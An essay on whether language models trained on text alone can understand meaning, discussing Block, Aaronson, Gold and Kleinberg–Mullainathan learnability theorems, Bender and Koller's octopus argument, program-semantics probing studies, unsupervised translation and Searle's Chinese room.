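The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses the weakness of the giant table in an argument about intelligence. It describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large, well-funded team could, in principle, list all those in which one side's remarks are sensible. Block suggests that the team might answer every question as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

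The machine would give a sensible answer to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves would be no evidence of his own ability at chess. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it isn't intelligent.

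Block's example is effective against someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, because a definition has to cover every possible case, including machines too large to build. The example is a much weaker guide to real machines, because it depends on ignoring the size of the table. If each word left ten sensible choices for the next, there would be 10⁸⁰ sensible conversations of just 80 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour's conversation runs to thousands of words.

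Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that differences of this size matter philosophically. Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory a task needs grows with its size. If one program needs $n^2$ steps for a task of size $n$ and another needs $2^n$, then at $n=300$ the first needs 90,000 steps and the second about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Theorists call growth like $n^2$ polynomial and growth like $2^n$ exponential. Aaronson compares the gap to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. He admits that the labels can mislead, since a program that took $n^{10000}$ steps would be useless despite its polynomial growth. But the distinction usually matches which programs are practical, and someone who distinguishes only between finite and infinite misses it.

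Aaronson applies this to people who say that no computer could ever pass for human in conversation. He generously assumes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of every such exchange is finite, so a program that passes exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who still thinks that computers can't do it must make a claim about resources, for example that every successful program would need time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no good evidence for that claim and no proof against it. His argument about the table uses only arithmetic and doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

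A program's size also affects what we can infer from its sensible conversation. Several philosophers have replied to arguments like Block's that a compact program would be different, because it would need general concepts and ways of learning and reasoning to fit into a small space. Branwen similarly expected that a network unable to memorise every sum would learn addition. Aaronson finds the philosophers' reply interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program is conscious because it is compact. Size does at least show that GPT-3 wasn't answering new questions by looking up the whole exchange, because its 175 billion parameters can't hold a table of 10⁸⁰ conversations. It might still have been stitching together memorised fragments.

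Aaronson also reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that a compact program for human conversation might exist but take an exponential amount of work to find. Training is a search for such a program, so even a proof that some network of modest size could do a task would not show that training would find that network.

### What a theorem about unlimited text assumes

Mathematicians have proved several results about learners that see an endless stream of text. The proofs are correct, but each assumes a set-up that differs from ordinary training, and that difference determines whether the theorem predicts anything.

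In 1967 Mark Gold studied a game between a learner and an adversary. A language here is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and shows the learner only strings from it, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked, and it succeeds if its guess is always right from some point on.

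Gold proved that no learner can always succeed if the candidates include every finite language and one infinite language. Call the strings of the infinite language $s_1,s_2,s_3$ and so on. The proof runs as follows:

1. The adversary shows $s_1$ again and again until the learner guesses the language $\{s_1\}$. The learner must make this guess eventually, because the language might really be $\{s_1\}$, and then it would never see anything else.
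2. The adversary now adds $s_2$ and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses $\{s_1,s_2\}$, which it must do for the same reason.
3. The adversary continues in this way with $s_3$, $s_4$ and the rest.

Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so this is a legitimate way to present it. Yet the learner keeps going back to guessing finite languages and never settles on the right answer. A learner that never guessed a finite language would fail whenever the language was finite. More text doesn't help, since the learner already gets all of it.

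Gold's theorem depends mainly on the assumptions that the adversary can hold back the next string for as long as it likes, that the learner must name exactly the right language, and that the list of candidates is very broad. Ordinary training text doesn't come from an adversary. If each string turned up at random with some fixed probability, $s_2$ would soon appear and the delaying tactic would fail. In 1969 James Horning proved that learners can identify a large class of grammars from sentences that appear at random in this way. To get a prediction about a trained model from Gold's theorem, someone would have to add that its text arrives in the worst possible order and that its task requires it to settle on one exact grammar. A language model doesn't have to name a grammar, and training usually aims only to reduce its loss.

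Generating new strings in a language is much easier than identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but changed the learner's task. After each string it sees, the learner must produce a new one, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared. They assumed that every candidate language is infinite, since the learner could otherwise run out of new strings. They proved that one method succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends.

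The learner could start with the first candidate and move to the next whenever a string contradicts the current one, but this fails if a candidate listed before the true language contains that whole language plus other strings. Nothing the adversary shows will contradict that candidate, so the learner stays with it and may produce invalid strings forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore make the learner more cautious. A candidate is consistent if it contains every string so far, and critical if it is consistent and also lies inside every consistent candidate before it on the list. At step $t$, the learner takes the last critical candidate among the first $t$ and produces a new string from it. If the true language is number $z$, only $z-1$ candidates come before it, and each one that lacks some string of the true language stops being consistent when that string appears. After a finite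 time, all the earlier candidates that remain consistent contain the true language, so the true language is critical. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a later one that lies inside it, so every string the learner produces is valid, although the learner may never identify the true language.

A learner may need to know very little about a language to produce valid strings from it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strings are pairs of whole numbers, starting at 1. Language 1 contains every pair that begins with 1, language 2 every pair that begins with 1 or 2, and so on, and one further language contains all pairs. An adversary can prevent a learner from identifying the language with a version of Gold's trick, introducing a larger first number each time the learner settles on a guess. But a learner that always produces a new pair beginning with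 1 never makes a mistake. In every language except language 1, it leaves out the pairs that begin with a larger number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth. In their comparison, a learner that guesses too broadly is like a language model that invents facts, and a learner that becomes too narrow is like an image generator that keeps producing the same few kinds of picture.

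The theorem seems to favour the optimists, since it shows that a form-only learner can become a flawless speaker in this sense without identifying the language. Bender and Koller could reply that events on the islands change what counts as a sensible message to the octopus, so the valid messages don't form one fixed set. The theorem also requires every training string to be valid. If the "language" is the set of true sentences, real text doesn't meet this condition, because people write false sentences too.

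The theorem also doesn't specify when the mistakes will stop. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the list of candidate languages is finite, there is a number of different strings after which a learner can produce valid new ones indefinitely. No such number exists for identifying the language, even with two candidates. If one language contains all strings and the other only those of even length, the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one. A forecaster needs the bound for generation, but someone would still have to show that the true language is on a known finite list, calculate the bound, and establish that ordinary training works at least as well as the method in the proof. Without these premises, a model that kept producing invalid sentences would not contradict the theorem.

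A third result, from William Merrill and colleagues in 2021, concerns what a learner could work out about meaning from assertions. Assertions, such as unit tests in program code, are pieces of text that reveal whether two expressions have the same value. The learner could choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, and check without limit whether the two had the same value there. It then had to label each expression so that two expressions shared a label exactly when they meant the same thing.

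If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always give expressions with equal values the same label. To label an expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, and uses that one as the label. In arithmetic, "2+3", "4+1" and "5" would all get the label "5". The search always ends, because it reaches the expression itself if nothing earlier matches.

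If an expression's value can depend on the code around it, the task can become impossible for any program. Suppose the expression "n < M" appears in code that sets n to various whole numbers, where M is a fixed limit, possibly infinite, that the learner never sees. The learner must decide whether the expression always has the same value as "true". It does if M is infinite, but if M is a billion, the two differ once n reaches a billion. After any finite number of questions, the learner has tried only finitely many values of n, and M might be finite but larger than all of them, so no program can always stop with the right answer.

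Merrill and colleagues took this as a sign that text alone doesn't provide enough information to recover meaning fully. But the learner in the example fails at a yes-or-no task even though it may be wrong in very few situations. If it tries every value of n up to a billion, finds no difference and assumes there is none, it can be wrong only in code that uses larger numbers. A model with this fault might correctly answer almost every question anyone asked it. Anyone using the theorem to predict a visible failure would have to show that everyday language depends on context in the same damaging way, and that the cases a learner gets wrong are common enough to turn up in a test of some stated length.

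## What a real model's success or failure can show

Suppose someone names a test that no form-only learner could pass, and a model passes it. The claim is refuted only if the model really was a form-only learner. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. A prediction never follows from a hypothesis alone, but only from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions:

$$(H\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\Rightarrow O$$

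If the observation $O$ doesn't occur, then the hypothesis $H$ or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Rather than give up the theory, astronomers dropped the assumption that they knew of every large planet, and found Neptune. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others. Philosophers now call this idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

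Tests of language models depend on at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | Who is tempted to drop it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned only from text | A sceptic, after a pass | Examine how the developer trained it |
| It had not memorised the answer | A sceptic, after a pass | Search the training data and write new questions |
| The prompt brings out the ability | An optimist, after a failure | Try other prompts, chosen in advance |
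| The test measures the ability in question | Either | Compare the results with other tests of it |

Dropping an assumption is legitimate, but how reasonable it is depends on how sure people were of it before the test. Suppose a sceptic is 60% confident that no form-only learner could pass and, independently, 90% confident that this model is one. If both beliefs are true, the model can't pass. Assume that it is equally likely to pass in every other case. After a pass, the sceptic's confidence in the claim should be

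$$\frac{0.6\times0.1}{1-0.6\times0.9}\approx0.13$$

while confidence that the model is form-only falls only from 90% to 78%. But if the sceptic had started out 50% sure that the model was form-only, confidence in the claim would fall only to 43%. The same pass is much weaker evidence when nobody has checked how the model learned.

### Whether unit tests count as grounding

It can be hard to agree on what counts as learning from text alone, as in the dispute over whether a model could learn to run Java programs from code alone. Bender and Koller said a learner able to use unit tests would have "partial grounding", while Michael replied that predicting a test's expected result already amounts to running the function.

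*To Dissect an Octopus* adds that code contains clues besides unit tests. For example, a program that looks up an item in a list nearly always uses a whole number within the list's length, which is evidence about the arithmetic that produced the number. The paper also points out that every learning system favours some patterns over others from the start. If a general tendency to notice regularities counts as help from the developer, no learner is form-only.

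An invented example shows what a unit test can add. Suppose that a language for controlling a robot has the commands `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, and that programmers choose commands at random. If the two commands exchanged meanings, the programmers would write exactly the same code with exactly the same probability. Call the two possible sets of meanings $M_1$ and $M_2$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid\text{code})}{P(M_2\mid\text{code})}=\frac{P(\text{code}\mid M_1)}{P(\text{code}\mid M_2)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

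because the middle fraction is 1. So no amount of this code favours either set. A single unit test in which a robot facing north runs `turnLeft` and ends up facing west is enough for a learner to predict the results of later turns. It still doesn't show the learner which direction "west" refers to, since east and west could be exchanged throughout the text as well. But the Java test only asks for a program's output, and for that the learner doesn't need to know.

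Real programmers don't choose commands at random, so their code may contain more clues than randomly generated code. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that unlimited unit tests are enough to learn meaning in some languages but not in others. They also note that ordinary sentences can work like unit tests. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions refer to the same animal, and people tend to say things they believe.

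"Three plus five equals eight" also asserts that two expressions have the same value. If unit tests count as grounding, so should sentences like this one, which means a model trained on the web is not a form-only learner. GPT-3 would then not be a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, but the claim would no longer apply to any language model that people actually use.

### Models trained on programs

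In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested what a model learns from programs paired with examples of their results. The programs controlled Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid, using five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five starting grids, the grid the program produced from each, and then the program itself, which was six to ten commands long. They wrote the examples as text and trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token.

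Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program 92.4% of the time that worked for all five. For the first half of training, the figure stayed at around 10% and the programs were very repetitive. Three-quarters of the way through, the programs were varied but only 25% worked, so most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard then looked for signs that the model kept track of the robot while writing. They trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it, using the model's internal numbers after each command. The training text never included these intermediate states. The simplest probe averaged 63% across the three predictions, and the most complex averaged 82%.

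But the model's internal numbers might only record the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out their effects itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard kept the internal numbers, changed what the commands meant, and trained new probes to find where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the model stored only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

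| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model stored something about the robot. The last column is the less fair comparison, though it looks like the strongest evidence, because four of the five commands turn the robot under those meanings, compared with two originally. That makes the robot's direction harder to follow whatever the model stores. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, but the drop is then only two to six percentage points. Even a model that tracked the robot perfectly might show a small drop, because the exchanged path is often a mirror image of the real one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model represented some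 of the robot's movements, but it doesn't show how much of the probes' success came from the model.

Memorization can't fully explain the result. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never showed the robot's state after any of the first five commands. Yet the most complex probe found the robot's direction at those points 87% to 89% of the time.

The experiment contradicts Bender and Koller's statement that a developer must equip a learner to interpret unit tests, because next-token prediction was enough. It doesn't contradict their original Java case, which excluded sample inputs and outputs. The programs were also much simpler than typical Java programs, with no loops or conditions. Jin and Rinard asked the model to write programs, whereas Bender and Koller wanted one that could run them. It is unclear whether the model used its information about the robot.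 Rinard says in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the experiments were "not designed to answer" that question.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did ask models to run programs. Eleven general-purpose models had to give the final value of every variable in programs written in a simplified version of C. On 162 short programs written by people, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 100% without being shown any rules for the language. These models had learned from far more than bare code, so this result doesn't refute the Java claim either.

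Thimmaiah and colleagues next supplied written rules and altered them, so that, for example, "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. With one of their two ways of writing the rules, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Usual meanings | Meanings exchanged | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
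| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

A model that keeps adding after the examiner has redefined "+" has learned the symbol's usual meaning and can't set it aside. The weaker models' failures are therefore evidence about their ability to follow new rules, not about whether they had learned what "+" means. Gemini's score shows that language models can have this ability, though exchanging the meanings still cut its accuracy from 69% to 26% on computer-generated programs of about 800 lines.

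Before the main experiment, Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested one of their auxiliary assumptions, that the models could understand the formal notation. Most models matched each formal rule to its plain English description almost perfectly, so it is hard to blame the notation for their failures. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, addressed another possible explanation, that the earlier tasks needed too many steps. They asked open models only whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it had broken. The models still tended to rely on the usual meanings.

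### Translation without paired sentences

Bender and Koller accepted that a system would seem to contradict them if it learned from unpaired text in two languages and translated as accurately as one trained on example translations. But they allowed that translation might not require understanding.

Researchers were already making progress on this in 2017. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues trained a system to convert sentences from both languages into a shared internal code and reconstruct sentences from it. The system scored 15.1 out of 100 on a standard English–French test using BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

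About five months later, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) reached 28.1 in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, partly through back-translation. The system translates a real French sentence into rough English, then trains on recovering the French from that English. The training target is always a good sentence because a person wrote it, and the training pairs improve as the system's English improves.

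Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (*Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation*, 2018) built a system that came within two to five BLEU points of one trained on paired sentences. But their system used an older statistical method, so the comparison doesn't meet Bender and Koller's condition. A small difference in BLEU can also accompany a large difference in meaning, because a translation that leaves out "not" still shares nearly all its words with the correct one. Researchers later tried the task with language models, as in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021). But when a model is trained on the web, someone has to check how many ready-made translations its training text contained.

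Even if the gap closed completely, a system might be matching patterns without connecting either language to the world, because words for related things tend to occur in similar patterns in different languages. It is therefore reasonable to say that much translation needs no understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. But some sentences seem to need more. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a French translator has to decide whether "it" is the trophy (*il*) or the suitcase (*elle*). Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. A sceptic who accepts that ordinary translation needs no understanding could still predict that systems trained on unpaired text will keep getting such pairs of sentences wrong.

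The same idea applies to Bender and Koller's case of a model trained on text and, separately, on photographs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the internal codes of text models and image models are so similar in structure that a simple linear transformation can align them. It presents this as evidence against the octopus argument. The strength of that evidence depends on how researchers find the transformation. If they fit it to photographs with captions, the captions provide the link that Bender and Koller left out. If they can find it from the two structures alone, as in unpaired translation, a model could in principle count the jumping dogs.

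### Revisions that predict something new

People can always respond to a bad result by changing an assumption, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes. He thought it reasonable for scientists to protect a theory's central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. He called an adjustment progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only protects the theory from the bad result.

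Neptune is the standard example of success, because astronomers could use the adjustment to work out where to point their telescopes. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later proposed an unseen planet called Vulcan to explain why Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit without it. Proposing Vulcan was respectable because astronomers could look for it, but it would not have been respectable to say after each failed search that the planet must be too faint to see.

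By this standard, Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests is better than it first looks, because it leads to a prediction researchers can check. If unit tests provide the missing grounding, a model trained on code without them should be much worse at running programs. As it stands, their reply about translation only protects their claim, because they don't say what a system without understanding would still get wrong. Adding the prediction about trophies and suitcases would make that reply progressive. Leora Morgenstern replied that a pass on the Winograd Schema Challenge would show a fault in the test. That implied the test had flaws, and researchers then found some.

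Optimists often blame the prompt when a model fails. Michael describes an experiment in which the language model BERT had to complete "A robin is not a ___" and its top suggestions included "robin" and "bird". He suggests that BERT may have been able to give a true answer but didn't because its training rewarded likely words, not true statements. This explanation leads to a new prediction, that the same model will do well with a better prompt and no further training. But an optimist who tries prompts until one works may put the answer into the prompt, so the successful prompt should also be tested on new questions.

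Lakatos set no deadline for a theory to recover, so his standard can't show that either side must give up now. It is more useful for judging individual replies.

### What counts as a pure language model

Bender and Koller's boldest claim was about "any pure LM". GPT-3 in 2020 was one, because it learned only by predicting text. Most leading chatbots now are not, because developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on tasks in which they run programs and see the results.

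Each addition supplies something that Bender and Koller said was missing. Images can link words to things. Ratings carry information about whether an answer served the asker's purpose, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by communicative intent. A model that runs code during training gets the outputs that the Java case excluded. So a sceptic can fairly say that a current chatbot's success doesn't refute a claim about pure language models, but can't then use its mistakes as evidence for that claim.

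Optimists have the opposite problem, because a real model's success may not come from text alone. Rothschild calls language models a "possibility proof" that exposure to large amounts of text can unlock significant cognitive abilities by itself. He has a good answer to the worry about memorisation. A model can avoid reasoning only if its training data contained the question and the answer together as one passage, and there isn't enough text in the world for that to be usual. Even choosing a suitable passage from memory would take a lot of inference. But one of his examples, about a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had also trained on images, sound and human feedback, so it is weaker evidence about text alone than the same answer from GPT-3 would have been.

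Some philosophical arguments also depend on the older, text-only kind of model. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, and that language models can't intend to refer to things because they have learned only from text. The premise about training is false of a model trained on photographs. A defender would have to argue that photographs aren't enough for that intention either, which is a different and more ambitious claim.

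Researchers who want to test the original claim could use a base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not gone through the later stages of training. Base models are a less pure test than they were in 2020, because the web now contains many answers written by chatbots. A new base model trained on those answers can learn indirectly from the images and ratings used to train the chatbots.

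### Searle's room and the meaning of a test score

John Searle had already made that more ambitious claim in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who looks up Chinese characters by their shapes in an English rule book and copies out the shapes it prescribes. The person's answers satisfy Chinese speakers. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the person runs one without understanding Chinese.

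Critics replied that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Some critics think this begs the question, since the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that the person has no access to. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras. Searle said the cameras would only send the person more symbols.

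This last answer separates Searle from Bender and Koller. They think that connecting a learner to the world can supply what it lacks, so for them cameras could help. A form-only learner that conversed perfectly would also refute their claim but not his. Writers don't always keep the two positions apart. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) presents the octopus's messages as lacking intrinsic meaning even if they seem sensible "in all situations", a version that no model's behaviour could count against.

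Anyone who does treat behaviour as evidence still has to assume that the test measures the right thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure, which is something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers often skip checking for this and treat a score on a mathematics test as if it were mathematical ability. Yet changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can alter a model's score considerably.

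One remedy is to look for a common cause behind the scores on many tests. Kearns found that the statistical methods psychologists use for this go wrong with AI, because the common cause they identify is mostly the AI model's size. Methods based on scaling laws ignore measurement error in the scores. Kearns combined the two approaches in a method where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. This method predicted scores on unseen tests better than the scaling-law method did. It can show that several tests measure something in common beyond size, but people still disagree about whether to call that "understanding".

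Seeing how an ability carries over to a different task may be more informative. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes models that navigated New York well. When researchers used the models' answers to reconstruct the street map they implied, they found hundreds of imaginary streets, some with impossible orientations. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa compares Kepler with Newton. Both could predict the orbits of the planets, so they would have scored the same on a test of orbits alone, but Newton's ideas also worked on new problems.

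### An experiment both sides could accept

The Java case is best suited to a joint experiment because researchers can control all the text a model sees and calculate every right answer. They would invent a programming language, so that nothing about it exists on the web, and use software to translate a large collection of real programs into it, without comments or meaningful names. The programs need to be real because randomly generated ones might contain no clues to what the commands mean. The researchers would then train four models with the same design, each on different text.

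| Training text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Programs alone | This is Bender and Koller's original case |
| Programs with unit tests | This is the case they conceded |
| Programs with unit tests whose expected results are in random order | The text looks similar but doesn't show what any program does |
| Programs with a record of each step in running them | This checks that the design can learn the task at all |

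The last model should succeed. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on such records in a small language called MicroPy ran human-written programs it had not seen in training, and got every token correct.

A direct request for a program's output would be an unfair test of a model that has seen only programs, because it would not have learned to respond to such requests. Instead, the researchers would train copies of each model, and of a fifth model that had seen no programs, on 10, 100, 1,000 or more worked examples. They would record how many examples each model needed to give the correct output for 90% of 2,000 new programs. This number measures how much the model still had to learn after its earlier training. They would repeat everything with ten and a hundred times as much code.

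Each side would publish its forecast before training starts. If Bender and Koller's original claim is right, the model trained only on programs should need about as many examples as the one that had seen no programs, however much code it read. Their remark about unit tests implies that such tests help an ordinary text predictor little, so correct tests should help no more than scrambled ones. Michael's reply implies that correct tests should help a great deal, and Jin and Rinard's results make that more likely. Someone who expects text alone to be enough would have to predict that the programs-only model needs fewer examples the more code it reads, and say how many it needs at each amount of code.

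Both sides would also have to agree that the experiment would count for neither of them if the model trained on step-by-step records failed. The results would apply directly only to programs. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn from text than code is, so even a clear success for the programs-only model would not show that the octopus could learn English.
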